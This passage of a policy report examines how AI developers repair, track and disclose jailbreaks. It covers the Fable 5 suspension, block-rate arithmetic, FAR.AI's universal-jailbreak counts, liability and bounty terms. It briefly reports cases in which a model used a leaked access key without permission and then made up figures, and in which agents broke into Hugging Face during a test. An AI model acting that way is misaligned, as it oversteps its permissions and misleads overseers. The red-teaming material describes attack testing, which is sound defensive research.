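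The most drastic option is to restrict the model to vetted customers or withdraw it. This stops outsiders from using even undiscovered variants of the jailbreak, but it also takes the model away from legitimate users, as the June suspension did.

### The repair of Fable 5

Anthropic's June fix for Fable 5 is one of the few for which a developer has published a measured result. Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier targeting the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Very rarely, the model may still provide information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The fix also caused more false alarms in routine coding.

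The 99% figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic did not publish the number of attempts behind it. Even if no attempts succeed, a developer needs about 300 of them to say with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below 1%. Anthropic also did not explain what counted as a case. Blocking 99% of repetitions of Amazon's prompts would be a much weaker result than blocking 99% of new variants.

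It is also unclear how quickly the company made the repair, because it gave no date for deploying the new classifier. Amazon reported the jailbreak between 9 and 11 June, and the repaired Fable 5 returned to the public about three weeks later, on 1 July. But the model was offline for most of that time, and the negotiations with the government may have taken longer than the engineering.

### What a 99% block rate means

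If a safeguard has a 99% chance of stopping each attempt and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). "Over 99%" also covers a wide range of possible block rates.

| Block rate | At least one success in 10 attempts | In 100 attempts | In 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
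| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Real attempts are not independent, so an estimate that assumes they are can be too high or too low. A classifier usually gives the same verdict on the same text, so an attacker who resends a blocked prompt 100 times may gain almost nothing. In the extreme case, 1% of variants always work and the rest never do. An attacker who keeps repeating one variant then has a 1% chance of success, compared with 63% if the 100 attempts were independent.

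A skilled attacker would do better than the formula predicts, because each block reveals something about what to change. But a run of blocked requests from one account also gives the developer good reason to investigate it, so the attacker may not get 100 attempts.

A single successful attempt may also do no harm. Anthropic says this about the cases its new classifier misses, and the jailbreak mostly unblocked work that weaker models could already do. Serious hacking also takes many steps. If a task had 20 steps and each attempt at a step succeeded 1% of the time, an attacker would need about 2,000 attempts on average. But this argument fails if one success makes later steps easier, or if a single answer contains everything the attacker needs.

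### Counting the harmless requests

Before deploying a stricter classifier, the developer should run it on a sample of ordinary traffic and have people review what it flags. Tests that contain only attacks can't measure how many honest customers the classifier will interrupt.

Even a small increase in wrongly blocked requests can affect far more customers than attackers. If Larkfield AI, the invented company, handles 10 million requests a day and a repair raises the share it wrongly blocks by 0.1 percentage points, 10,000 more requests are interrupted every day, perhaps to stop a jailbreak that a few dozen people are using. The repair could still be worth it if those people might cause a catastrophe, but it probably isn't for a minor jailbreak.

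Anthropic has published how much it later reduced these errors, but not how much the June classifier increased them. In the company's testing, the August update cut how often Fable 5 switched to a weaker model over biology by about 85%. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity.

The second figure partly reflects a change in the rules rather than a classifier getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Fable 5.1 may now look for software vulnerabilities, though it still may not develop exploits for them, so some requests that the older classifiers blocked are now allowed.

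Under the new rule, Fable 5.1 can probably list vulnerabilities without any jailbreak, and such a list was most of what Amazon's researchers obtained from the June jailbreak. Only the exploit demonstration would still clearly break the rules. A developer can thus close part of a jailbreak by deciding that the output was acceptable after all. This can be sensible, but reporting it as a repair gives a false impression of the developer's safeguards.

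### Blocking a whole class of jailbreaks

Early research on rapid repair suggested that a developer might be able to block a whole class of jailbreaks by taking a few examples, generating many variants and training a safeguard on them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave rely on this idea to argue that developers could fix jailbreaks much faster than they do.

Developers have since built far more elaborate defences into their products. Anthropic deployed its Constitutional Classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI added several layers of defence to ChatGPT Agent that July. Timm and colleagues think the strongest safeguards they tested came from more than a year of repeatedly testing and improving systems like these. They consider the current versions imperfect but much more robust than the early ones.

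This supports part of the early hope, since developers can learn from examples and their safeguards improve when they keep doing so. But one round of fixes doesn't seem to be enough to stop experts. AISI found new universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round of testing, after OpenAI had responded to the earlier ones.

The advantage may also shift back and forth between attackers and defenders as both develop new methods. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency meet monthly with developers to monitor this balance.

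### Retesting, and keeping the attack as a test

After deployment, someone should repeat the original tests on the live product, because it may differ from the version the engineers repaired. The tester should also try new variants, and preferably should not have worked on the repair. A configuration problem prevented AISI from checking GPT-5.5's final safeguards, which is one reason to schedule this retest before the release date.

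The developer then keeps the attack as a regression test and reruns it whenever the model or its safeguards change, to check whether the old problem has come back. This is especially important after a change meant to block fewer harmless requests. In its account of its looser biology classifier, Anthropic gives no results for old jailbreaks, though it says its classifiers have to withstand them.

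Timm and colleagues recommend turning each discovered jailbreak into a reusable template, so that later tests cover the technique and not just one prompt. Their results for two versions of SpaceXAI's model suggest that developers should rerun these tests in every field. Among attacks designed by an expert, 10 were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. It is unknown whether SpaceXAI tried to fix the biology jailbreaks, but a company that retested only biology would have greatly overestimated the new model's resistance to jailbreaks.

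### What a tracking record needs

A developer with dozens of reports also needs to track which repairs are finished. Anthropic probably has some kind of list. Its draft severity scale lets a grader raise a jailbreak's level if it "link[s] together with other open findings", which would be hard to judge without a record of those findings.

The following record is a proposal. It leaves out the working prompt, which the developer can store separately under tighter access.

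| Field | What to record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | One person responsible for the repair | Each team assumes another is working on it |
| Affected models | Every model tested, with the result | The flagship gets a repair while an older model stays open |
| Severity | The grade, its component scores and the date | Nobody notices that a leak or a stronger model has made the grade too low |
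| Status | Reported, reproduced, temporarily limited, repaired, left open deliberately or now allowed | "Mitigated" covers everything from a full repair to a change in the rules |
| Dates | First report, acknowledgement, reproduction, temporary measure, repair and retest | Nobody can calculate the delays |
| Retest result | Successes, attempts and the version tested | Nobody can check the claim that the repair works |

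A company can use these dates to calculate how long it took to acknowledge a report and how long it took to fix the jailbreak. It should count both from when the report first reaches anyone at the company. Larkfield's classifier team never heard about the jailbreak reported to Dana at the help desk. If Larkfield counted only from when that team opened a report, its figures would not show the missed report.

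Time to fix can also mislead because it only includes jailbreaks that the company has fixed. Suppose Larkfield fixes nine jailbreaks in five days each but has still not fixed a tenth after 200 days. Its average time to fix is five days. The company should therefore also record how many jailbreaks are open at each level of severity, and for how long.

These measures would be easy to manipulate. A company could mark a jailbreak as fixed after blocking one prompt, then record the next variant as a new finding with a new start date. Linking variants to the original entry and reopening it if the fix fails would make this harder.

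### What developers publish

The public targets that come closest to these measures mostly concern other kinds of problem.

| Company and type of finding | Published target | What has to happen by then |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, software vulnerability | 3 business days | OpenAI acknowledges the report |
| OpenAI, misalignment that is ready for disclosure | 6 business days | OpenAI publishes a report |
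| OpenAI, misalignment that needs a minor investigation | 12 business days | OpenAI publishes a report |
| OpenAI, misalignment that needs a larger investigation | No fixed time | OpenAI decides case by case |
| Anthropic, most severe jailbreaks | Immediately after confirming severity | Anthropic starts deploying preliminary mitigations |

None of these is a deadline for completing a fix. The three-day target comes from OpenAI's policy for assigning entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. OpenAI explicitly excludes jailbreaks from that policy and asks people to report them through other channels.

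Anthropic's promise covers jailbreaks, but the time limit starts only once the company has confirmed the severity, so a slow investigation wouldn't break the promise. The threshold is also very high. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastating effect against power grids or banks.

OpenAI has a more general process for safety incidents, described in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Reports can come from automated monitoring, employees, customer support tickets, regulators or the press. Staff assess the severity and notify the appropriate teams, which investigate the cause and contain the problem. OpenAI then works on a longer-term solution and may write a retrospective. Including support tickets is sensible, since Larkfield lost its report there. But the framework's section on incidents sets no deadline for repairs and doesn't specify whether a jailbreak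 counts as an incident before anyone has misused it.

OpenAI is more specific about who does what when it finds vulnerabilities in other companies' software. A security program manager coordinates the disclosures and keeps the records. The company could give someone the same job for jailbreaks of its own models, and may already have done so internally.

Neither Anthropic's account of the June repair nor the incident section of OpenAI's framework includes the number or age of open jailbreaks. Outsiders can sometimes roughly estimate repair times from dates in announcements and system cards, but only for the cases a company chose to describe.

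### OpenAI's scheme for misalignment incidents

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI introduced a more systematic process for a related problem: models that act against their intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes how OpenAI tracks, investigates and discloses such cases. In one of the six cases OpenAI published that day, a model found an exposed access key in a public code repository and used it without permission. When the model still couldn't get the figures it was looking for, it made them up.

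A jailbreak differs from the six cases because a user deliberately gets the model to misbehave. Rai writes in *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems* that OpenAI also plans to report failures of existing safety measures. These might include some jailbreaks.

Any employee can flag a case. Investigators then establish what happened, what remains unknown and whether it affected anyone outside the company, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents*. They assign the case to one of the three tracks in the table above. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the slowest track is for complex cases, such as the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test.

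The deadlines could make a real difference. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that OpenAI admitted its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc" and that it had often waited until it could combine several cases or add them to a system card. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* dates the earliest of the six cases to October 2025, so the public learned of it about 11 months later.

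Parts of the scheme would work well for jailbreaks. If Larkfield had let any employee flag a finding and assigned someone to investigate it, Dana would have known where to send hers. A published deadline would also make it harder to leave a difficult case untouched.

A version of the scheme for jailbreaks would need different publication rules. OpenAI is prepared to describe some misalignment before it has finished investigating or fixing it. This is usually fairly safe because learning that a model hid its mistakes doesn't help an attacker much, but a description of an unfixed jailbreak might. The scheme could set a deadline for publishing the jailbreak's severity, the affected models and the status of the fix, while withholding the technique. The developer might still need to delay naming the model if the news would send attackers looking for an easy jailbreak.

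The scheme also doesn't provide a full count. OpenAI's technical staff decide which cases to publish, and the company said the first six were not a full account of known cases or evidence of how often misalignment occurs. If a developer reported jailbreaks this way, outsiders would get useful examples but still couldn't tell how many remained unfixed.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard and minimal standard

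Outsiders can measure some effects of a company's fixes without seeing its records. In June and July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four companies' models and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each.

The researchers started with 67 building blocks for attacks, which can form more than 100 million valid combinations. They chose 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed another 500. The researchers first tested each attack on eight harmful requests in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. If an attack succeeded on at least half the requests in a field, they tested it on 24 new requests in that field. Those that succeeded on half of these were then tested on all 72 requests in the field, where they had to reach FAR.AI's 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak.

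| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-designed attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found, lower bound only |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found, lower bound only |

Timm and colleagues estimate that the strongest model costs more than a hundred times as much to jailbreak as the weakest. They assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so their dollar figures are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

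The expert's results are more worrying for the two weaker models. More than three quarters of the expert's attacks were universal on Grok 4.5 in at least one field, and almost half were on Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, the expert mostly exploited the same weak points as the random search, but more effectively, so Google and SpaceXAI may be able to block many of these attacks with far fewer repairs.

The zeros are good evidence that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resist common attacks, but many jailbreaks could still exist. If three in every 1,000 combinations worked on a model, a random search of 1,000 would find none about 5% of the time. With 100 million combinations, that rate would mean 300,000 working attacks. The expert also found none, which makes such a high number less likely.

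FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which take more resources but can be particularly effective against strong safeguards, and it didn't test long agentic tasks. These gaps probably help explain why AISI broke GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards repeatedly while FAR.AI found nothing. AISI also had much more information about how the safeguards worked.

FAR.AI based its Minimal Standard for Safeguards on the same set of attacks. To meet the standard, a model needs reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards that stop any known or easily discovered version of these attacks from reliably producing actionable help in the five fields. FAR.AI considers this a minimum because several developers already have defences that meet it, and does not consider a model secure just because it passes.

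A developer that leaves a reliable, known jailbreak of this kind unfixed would fail the standard. But the main text sets no deadline for fixes and doesn't require developers to respond to reports. A developer could therefore ignore every message from outside researchers and still pass if its model withstood the listed attacks.

FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted version of its report before publication, so Google and SpaceXAI have the details they need to start repairs. FAR.AI also plans to test each major new model. The next results could show whether the two companies have fixed these weaknesses, but not how long the fixes took.

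## Why developers keep jailbreaks undisclosed

Developers rarely publish when they first learned of a jailbreak or when the fix went live, and usually no one else knows either date. They keep quiet partly to protect the public and partly to protect themselves, and they will prefer to cite public safety even when they are protecting themselves.

A developer's reason for not disclosing a jailbreak can be judged by how much it justifies withholding, and from whom. The developer can publish the technique, or only the jailbreak's existence, its severity and whether there is a fix. It can also tell a government agency in confidence. Danger to the public may be a good reason not to publish the technique but a poor reason to hide the jailbreak from the government.

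### Reasons that protect the public

The most obvious danger of publishing a jailbreak is that someone will use it before the developer can fix it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. This danger is a strong reason to withhold the technique behind a serious jailbreak until it is fixed.

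The danger is much smaller, but not gone, if the developer tells only a government agency. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) warns that criminals could intercept safety reports, recipients could misuse them, and agencies may be unable to protect them. These are good reasons to choose recipients carefully and to send the working prompt only to people who need to test it.

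Developers have a reason to keep a jailbreak secret even after fixing it, because a blocked attack can still help someone develop a variant that works. A company could use this reason to keep every technique secret forever, but it can test whether the reason still applies. If new variants keep failing for several months on every model the company sells, most of the danger to its own customers has passed, although other companies' models may still be vulnerable.

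Developers can also argue that private jailbreaks make better tests, because a safeguard may block a public prompt only because it has learned that prompt's wording. But developers have often already trained their safeguards on the jailbreaks they keep private, which spoils the test in the same way unless they held some variants back. The argument is stronger for outside testers such as AISI, who can withhold an attack from the developer until the next model is ready, though this leaves the vulnerability unfixed in the meantime.

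### How likely is someone else to find the same jailbreak?

Secrecy protects the public only until attackers find the jailbreak on their own. In a simple model where other people find a given jailbreak at a constant average rate *r*, the chance that at least one of them finds it within time *T* is 1 − e^(−*rT*). At a rate of 0.1 per week, the chance is about 10% after one week and 63% after ten.

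*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) measures something similar for software flaws. It uses years of security reports for Firefox and for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, to count how often a second person independently reported a flaw that someone had already reported. In the versions that ordinary people use, this happened to 8.63% of flaws in Chromium and 9.27% in Firefox. Patches took 81 and 74 days on average, respectively. The paper also cites an older figure of 7.69% for Microsoft's products, based on only 14 rediscovered flaws.

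If the Chromium rediscoveries happened within the average patching time, *r* is roughly 0.008 per week.

There seems to be no comparable figure for jailbreaks. The closest evidence is how long testers needed to find *any* serious jailbreak of a model. AISI took six hours to break GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, while bounty hunters spent an estimated 1,736 hours on Anthropic's production classifiers and found one high-risk vulnerability.

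Converting these hours into a rediscovery rate requires two more numbers, both invented here for illustration. Suppose attackers together spend 120 skilled hours a week on each model, about the work of three full-time people. Suppose also that the jailbreak the developer is keeping secret makes up 1 in 100 of the jailbreaks attackers find in the weaker model, which has many, and 1 in 10 of those they find in the better-defended model, which has few.

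| Finding | *r* per week | Found again within 1 week | Within 4 weeks | Within 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium flaw | 0.008 | 0.8% | 3% | 9% |
| Jailbreak, 6 hours per find (illustrative) | 0.2 | 18% | 55% | 91% |
| Jailbreak, 1,736 hours per find (illustrative) | 0.007 | 0.7% | 3% | 8% |

The close match between the first and last rows is a coincidence of the chosen numbers. Attackers without AISI's inside information would probably need more than six hours, and the rates change in proportion to both invented figures. A constant rate is also unrealistic, because many people may try a new general technique the week someone publishes it.

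Publishing a jailbreak technique makes it available to everyone at once, so keeping it secret helps most when others are unlikely to discover it on their own, as when a developer has strong safeguards. If experts can break a model in an afternoon, secrecy protects it much less, and its developer needs a quick fix far more. But such developers also have the most embarrassing findings, which gives them a reason to stay quiet.

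Rediscovery doesn't always lead to harm, since the second finder may be another researcher who reports the flaw. Atefi and colleagues also found that outside bug hunters, internal security teams and attackers tend to find different types of flaw. If the same is true of jailbreaks, the ones a developer keeps private may overlap little with the ones criminals have.

### Outsiders who hoard jailbreaks

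The browser figures include only people who filed a report. According to a New York Times article carried by The Indian Express, some people who find new jailbreaks keep them secret so they can use them before AI companies close the loophole.

Others may want to sell the jailbreaks they find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note Anthropic's warning that a malicious researcher might turn to a black market if there are no legitimate, well-paid ways to report them. People with good intentions can also have a reason to keep a jailbreak secret. For example, a security consultant whose ordinary work keeps triggering a classifier might not report a prompt that gets past it, although this is a guess about motives that no one has measured.

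A developer therefore can't treat a lack of reports as evidence that nobody else has a jailbreak. Searching its stored conversations for the technique is a much better check. The developer can also stop hoarders from using the jailbreak without publishing anything, by deploying a fix that covers the technique.

Developers' own rules affect how many people keep the jailbreaks they find to themselves. Reporting is more attractive when developers offer payment, credit or the right to eventually publish, and less attractive when they require permanent silence by contract.

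### Reasons that protect the company

Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, say a developer might not report safety problems because it worries about damage to its reputation, legal liability, the loss of commercially sensitive information, and competitors who stay silent.

Companies have reason to worry about their reputation, since publishing the results of a thorough search can make them look bad. Kolt and colleagues suggest removing developers' names from some of the reports that go to competitors and outside experts, but admit that readers might still guess the developer from the tests described. This would probably happen often, since there are only a handful of leading companies. But outside testing reduces the benefit of silence. After FAR.AI had counted hundreds of universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5, SpaceXAI had little to gain by keeping its own count private.

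Competition makes the problem worse because the first company to be open faces the disadvantages alone. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers commit to reporting together and pay a deposit, which they get back in stages as long as they take part in good faith. Concern about trade secrets can justify withholding how a classifier works, but not how long a repair took.

Launch dates also discourage disclosure. If a serious jailbreak is found shortly before release, the developer must either delay the launch or go ahead with the jailbreak unfixed, and publishing the finding would reveal which it chose. OpenAI still disclosed that AISI had been unable to verify GPT-5.5's final safeguards, even though the disclosure made its decision to launch look worse.

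### Could a record of a jailbreak help prove negligence?

Under US law, a company can be liable for negligence if its failure to take reasonable care harms someone. Suppose a criminal uses the prompt Dana tested at the fictional company Larkfield AI to write malware that shuts down a hospital, and the hospital sues. Larkfield might argue that it couldn't have foreseen this misuse, a defense that often protects a company when someone else did the damage. Dana's forwarded message would make that defense very hard to believe, because it shows an employee had already seen the prompt work.

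*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) argues that fear of liability could discourage companies from investigating or documenting risks, since "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". (Tort law lets injured people sue for compensation.) Barton-Cooper and Gleave apply this argument to jailbreaks and conclude that developers have an incentive to leave jailbreak reports unacknowledged.

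The 2024 article makes a prediction about incentives but gives no evidence that any developer has acted on them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that in April 2026 OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm from advanced AI, and later backed away from it. The testimony is evidence that OpenAI cared about liability, but not that it ignored any reports. xAI's automated reply to Barton-Cooper might also have a more ordinary explanation, such as staff not having time to read the mailbox.

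The incentive is probably weaker for reports from outsiders than for jailbreaks that staff find. The customer who wrote to Larkfield still has the message and its date, so ignoring it doesn't remove the evidence. A jailbreak found by an employee may leave no trace outside the company. If fear of lawsuits affects behaviour, it most likely leads to vaguer notes and less ambitious internal testing. Kolt and colleagues raise a related concern, that a legal duty to disclose test results could deter some developers from testing rigorously.

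#### Why ignoring a report may be negligent too

Courts can hold a company responsible for what it should have known, which lawyers call constructive knowledge, as well as for what it did know. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) cites a Pennsylvania case in which the court held that drug companies breach their duty of care if they keep selling a drug with "actual or constructive knowledge" that it is too harmful for anyone to use. Few jailbreaks make a model that harmful, but the court also described a range of duties, from issuing a warning to strengthening it to taking the product off the market. A developer has a similar range of options after a jailbreak report, and one that never reads its reports will struggle to show that it took reasonable care in choosing among them.

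Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts usually treat a failure to follow industry safety standards and customs as strong evidence of negligence. Anthropic has promised to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. If other developers do the same, leaving such reports unread will become harder to defend.

An ignored report could also increase the damages. Ramakrishnan notes that punitive damages generally depend on how outrageous the company's conduct looks to a judge and jury. Several families suing OpenAI over suicides allege that its chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o. Those claims don't concern jailbreaks, but a plaintiff with an unanswered jailbreak report could similarly argue that the company disregarded a safety warning.

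A written record can even help the company. In spring 2026 the security firm LayerX told Anthropic that a few plain sentences were enough to get Claude to attack a computer network. The Indian Express reported that the jailbreak still worked weeks later, and that closing it might also stop companies from using Claude to test their own defences. If someone had suffered an attack during those weeks, a dated note weighing the risk against the benefit to defenders would have been good evidence that Anthropic had taken care. It is unknown whether the company wrote one.

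Keeping a jailbreak undisclosed is therefore legally risky, though not always a bad choice for the company. Victims of a cyberattack may never learn that an AI model was involved, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to differ on when a developer is liable for others' misuse of its model, as they do on the liability of gun manufacturers. The risk looks greatest when an outsider has sent the company a clear, dated report of a serious jailbreak.

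#### Changing the incentive

Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could address the problem by requiring companies to investigate and document risks, making such records count as evidence of care, or imposing strict liability for certain kinds of risk. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was, so a record of what it knew matters much less.

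Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability should be the main tool for governing advanced AI, and he has since argued for strict liability. Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability gives a company too little reason to be careful about the worst outcomes. If the damage exceeds everything the company owns, it goes bankrupt whether or not it took precautions. Under a negligence rule, proof of reasonable care might still save it, so it has a reason to take care and keep good records.

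Kolt and colleagues propose a safe harbour, a rule that protects companies from liability arising from what they report. This is probably the most direct way to get companies to disclose jailbreaks. But the rule would have to protect reporting without excusing a company that reports a jailbreak and then leaves it unfixed for a year.

### Does the Fable 5 suspension reward silence?

A developer could easily conclude from the June suspension that quietly fixing a narrow jailbreak is far safer than telling the government about it. One reported jailbreak took Fable 5 offline for almost three weeks, and an official faulted Anthropic for having expected some jailbreaks. Business partners also have reason to hesitate before reporting one, since Amazon's warning led to the suspension of a product made by a company it partly owned.

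A developer could also conclude that Anthropic should have reported the jailbreak to officials before Amazon did. If Anthropic had gone to CAISI straight away with its comparison of weaker models, officials might have trusted its judgment more. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that the episode pushed Anthropic to open an unusually permissive channel for reports of cyber jailbreaks. Its arrangements for biological and chemical weapons remain much more restrictive, and they think the difference is due to outside pressure rather than the severity of the risk.

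Whether it makes sense for a developer to disclose a jailbreak depends mostly on who else has it. If outsiders know, the government will probably hear about it anyway, and the developer is better off explaining it itself. If only the company's own staff know, keeping quiet still looks commercially safer. The government could change this by promising to give developers that report first a fixed period for repairs before it issues any order. The safe harbour that Kolt and colleagues propose wouldn't be enough, because it covers legal liability but not export controls.

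### The rules developers apply to other people's software

OpenAI and Anthropic also use their models to find flaws in other developers' software, and both publish rules for disclosing those flaws. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a 90-day deadline applies to flaws it reports before 1 January 2027, and the timelines below apply to flaws it reports from that date. OpenAI published its rules in September 2025.

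| Situation | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Normal case | Shares details publicly after 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws or 45 days for others, or once there is a patch, if that is sooner | Sets no fixed deadline and usually waits for the vendor's consent |
| Attackers are already using the flaw | Aims for 7 days | May publish without consent |
| The vendor doesn't respond | Escalates to an outside coordinator after 15 days and publishes at the deadline | May publish or inform a government body |
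| The two sides disagree about severity | Generally accepts the software maintainer's view | May publish |

Neither company appears to have set a comparable deadline for publishing jailbreaks of its own models. OpenAI reserves the right to disclose a vendor's flaw publicly if the vendor fails to act with "appropriate diligence", but its bounty contracts deny that right to people who find jailbreaks in OpenAI's models.

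Developers have some justification for disclosing less about jailbreaks than about software vulnerabilities. Published details of a software vulnerability are of little use against anyone who has installed a good patch, but variants of a jailbreak may still work after the developer fixes the original.

But one reason for delaying disclosure of software vulnerabilities doesn't apply to jailbreaks of a model that its developer runs. Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a vulnerability is patched before publishing full technical details, to give people time to install the patch. A developer that runs its own model can give every user the fix at once.

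The deadlines also depend on someone outside the vendor being able to publish, and no outsider can do that when only the developer's own staff know about a jailbreak. The developer could instead promise, for example, to publish the severity and repair time of every serious jailbreak, but not the technique, within 45 days of the fix. Its own rules for disclosing flaws in other companies' software are a reasonable starting point.

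### What the Vulnerabilities Equities Process can and can't offer

The US government faces a similar choice when an agency discovers a software flaw that the vendor doesn't know about. It can tell the vendor or keep the flaw for its own operations. It decides through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where "equities" means the competing interests at stake. The National Security Agency runs the secretariat. The White House released the rules in November 2017, after critics alleged that major cyberattacks had exploited flaws the government had withheld, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes*.

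A developer can fix a jailbreak of its own model without disclosing it. When a government keeps a flaw in a vendor's software secret, the flaw stays open because the vendor doesn't know about it. The government may also want to use the flaw to attack someone, whereas a developer that keeps a jailbreak secret mainly gets a better test set and fewer difficult questions.

The analogy is much closer when a jailbreak also works on other companies' models. The developer then knows of a flaw in someone else's product, and its silence leaves that product exposed, as the government's would.

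A developer could adapt the formal decision process for both situations. This proposal would need little new procedure. For each serious jailbreak, someone would record who should be told, what to withhold and why, and when to reconsider. One member of the group making the decision would be assigned to argue for disclosure. That person would still work for the company, a weakness the government's process shares to some extent, since the National Security Agency has its own uses for undisclosed flaws. An outside member who could see the record, including the technique where necessary, would be a stronger check.

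## Reports from outside researchers, bounties and confidentiality agreements

When a developer's own staff find a jailbreak, the company alone decides what happens to it. An outsider who finds one can choose whether to report it, whom to tell, and whether to accept the developer's conditions. Those conditions differ widely between companies, and Anthropic's are stricter for biology than for hacking.

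### Where an outsider can send a jailbreak

The table compares the routes open to outsiders in 2026. Companies often change their terms, so the dates matter. Anthropic's biology terms and OpenAI's safety bounty date from March, and the Anthropic policy with the general email address dates from May. The other entries, including those for OpenAI's NDA, are based on what Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported in August.

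| Route | Who can report what | Payment | Promised response | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology bounty | Accepted applicants, universal jailbreaks | Up to $35,000 | None stated | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, public biology form | Anyone, universal jailbreaks | None mentioned | None stated | No terms stated |
| Anthropic, cyber channel | Anyone, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | None | No deadline known | Yes, after coordinating the timing with Anthropic |
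| Anthropic, email address | Anyone, any jailbreak | None mentioned | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI, private biology campaigns | Accepted applicants, while a campaign is open | Yes | None known | Only with OpenAI's consent |
| OpenAI, public safety bounty | Excludes jailbreaks, with possible exceptions | Case by case | None stated | No terms stated |
| Google, reporting tools in its products | Any user, individual answers | None known | None | No terms known |
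| SpaceXAI, email address | Anyone, any problem with a model | None known | None known | No terms known |
| Meta | Excludes jailbreaks, no other route known | None known | None known | No terms known |

### Anthropic's four routes

Anthropic's paid bounty programme is its most restrictive route for reporting jailbreaks. People apply to join the programme, which runs on HackerOne, a platform that manages bounties for many companies. Those accepted receive a set of harmful biology questions and free access to a copy of the latest model with its current classifiers. Anthropic pays on a sliding scale, up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that produces detailed answers.

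The January classifier study offers a rough estimate of what this work might pay. Its testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability. If that finding had earned $35,000, the reward would have averaged about $20 an hour across all testers, but more than $1,000 an hour for the finder, who needed 30 hours. These figures are only illustrative, because the real finding was not universal and the questions were different. Still, the bounty seems to work more like a prize than a wage, which may put off professionals who can charge clients by the hour.

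Someone who doesn't want to apply can use a public form to report universal jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) links to the form without mentioning payment, an NDA or a response time. The form seems to conflict with Barton-Cooper and Gleave's statement that researchers outside the bounty programmes have nowhere safe to send such a jailbreak. They may have missed the form, or Anthropic may have withdrawn it between March and August. Or they may not consider the form safe, because a researcher can't tell from the page whether Anthropic would object to the testing or to later publication.

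Jailbreaks on other subjects don't qualify for Anthropic's separate bounty on ordinary software flaws, but in the policy for that bounty Anthropic gives an email address for reporting them and asks for enough detail to replicate the problem. Anthropic also promises people who report vulnerabilities that it will acknowledge their reports within three business days, support their right to publish, and never try to stop anyone from reporting a similar flaw to another company. It is unclear from the policy whether these promises cover emailed jailbreaks.

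Anthropic opened its channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks after the June suspension. Anyone can submit a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing an NDA. They can also tell other affected companies, and they can publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the same for jailbreaks in biology and other subjects.

Someone who finds a technique that works on both hacking and biology questions can report it through the cyber channel, which pays nothing but eventually allows publication, or through the biology bounty, which might pay $35,000 but could require permanent confidentiality. The broadest jailbreaks are the most likely to fall under both sets of rules, and it is unclear from Anthropic's published terms which set would apply to someone who used both routes.

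### OpenAI's exclusion and its private campaigns

OpenAI launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 for problems that don't count as ordinary security flaws. It covers attacks in which someone else's text takes over a user's AI agent, for example to leak the user's private information, provided the attack works at least half the time. It also covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways of evading account bans. OpenAI (2026) writes in its announcement that jailbreaks are out of scope.

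OpenAI may still reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A serious jailbreak might meet the first condition but is less likely to meet the second, because jailbreaks rarely have a discrete fix. A researcher would have to submit the jailbreak to find out whether OpenAI considers it an exception.

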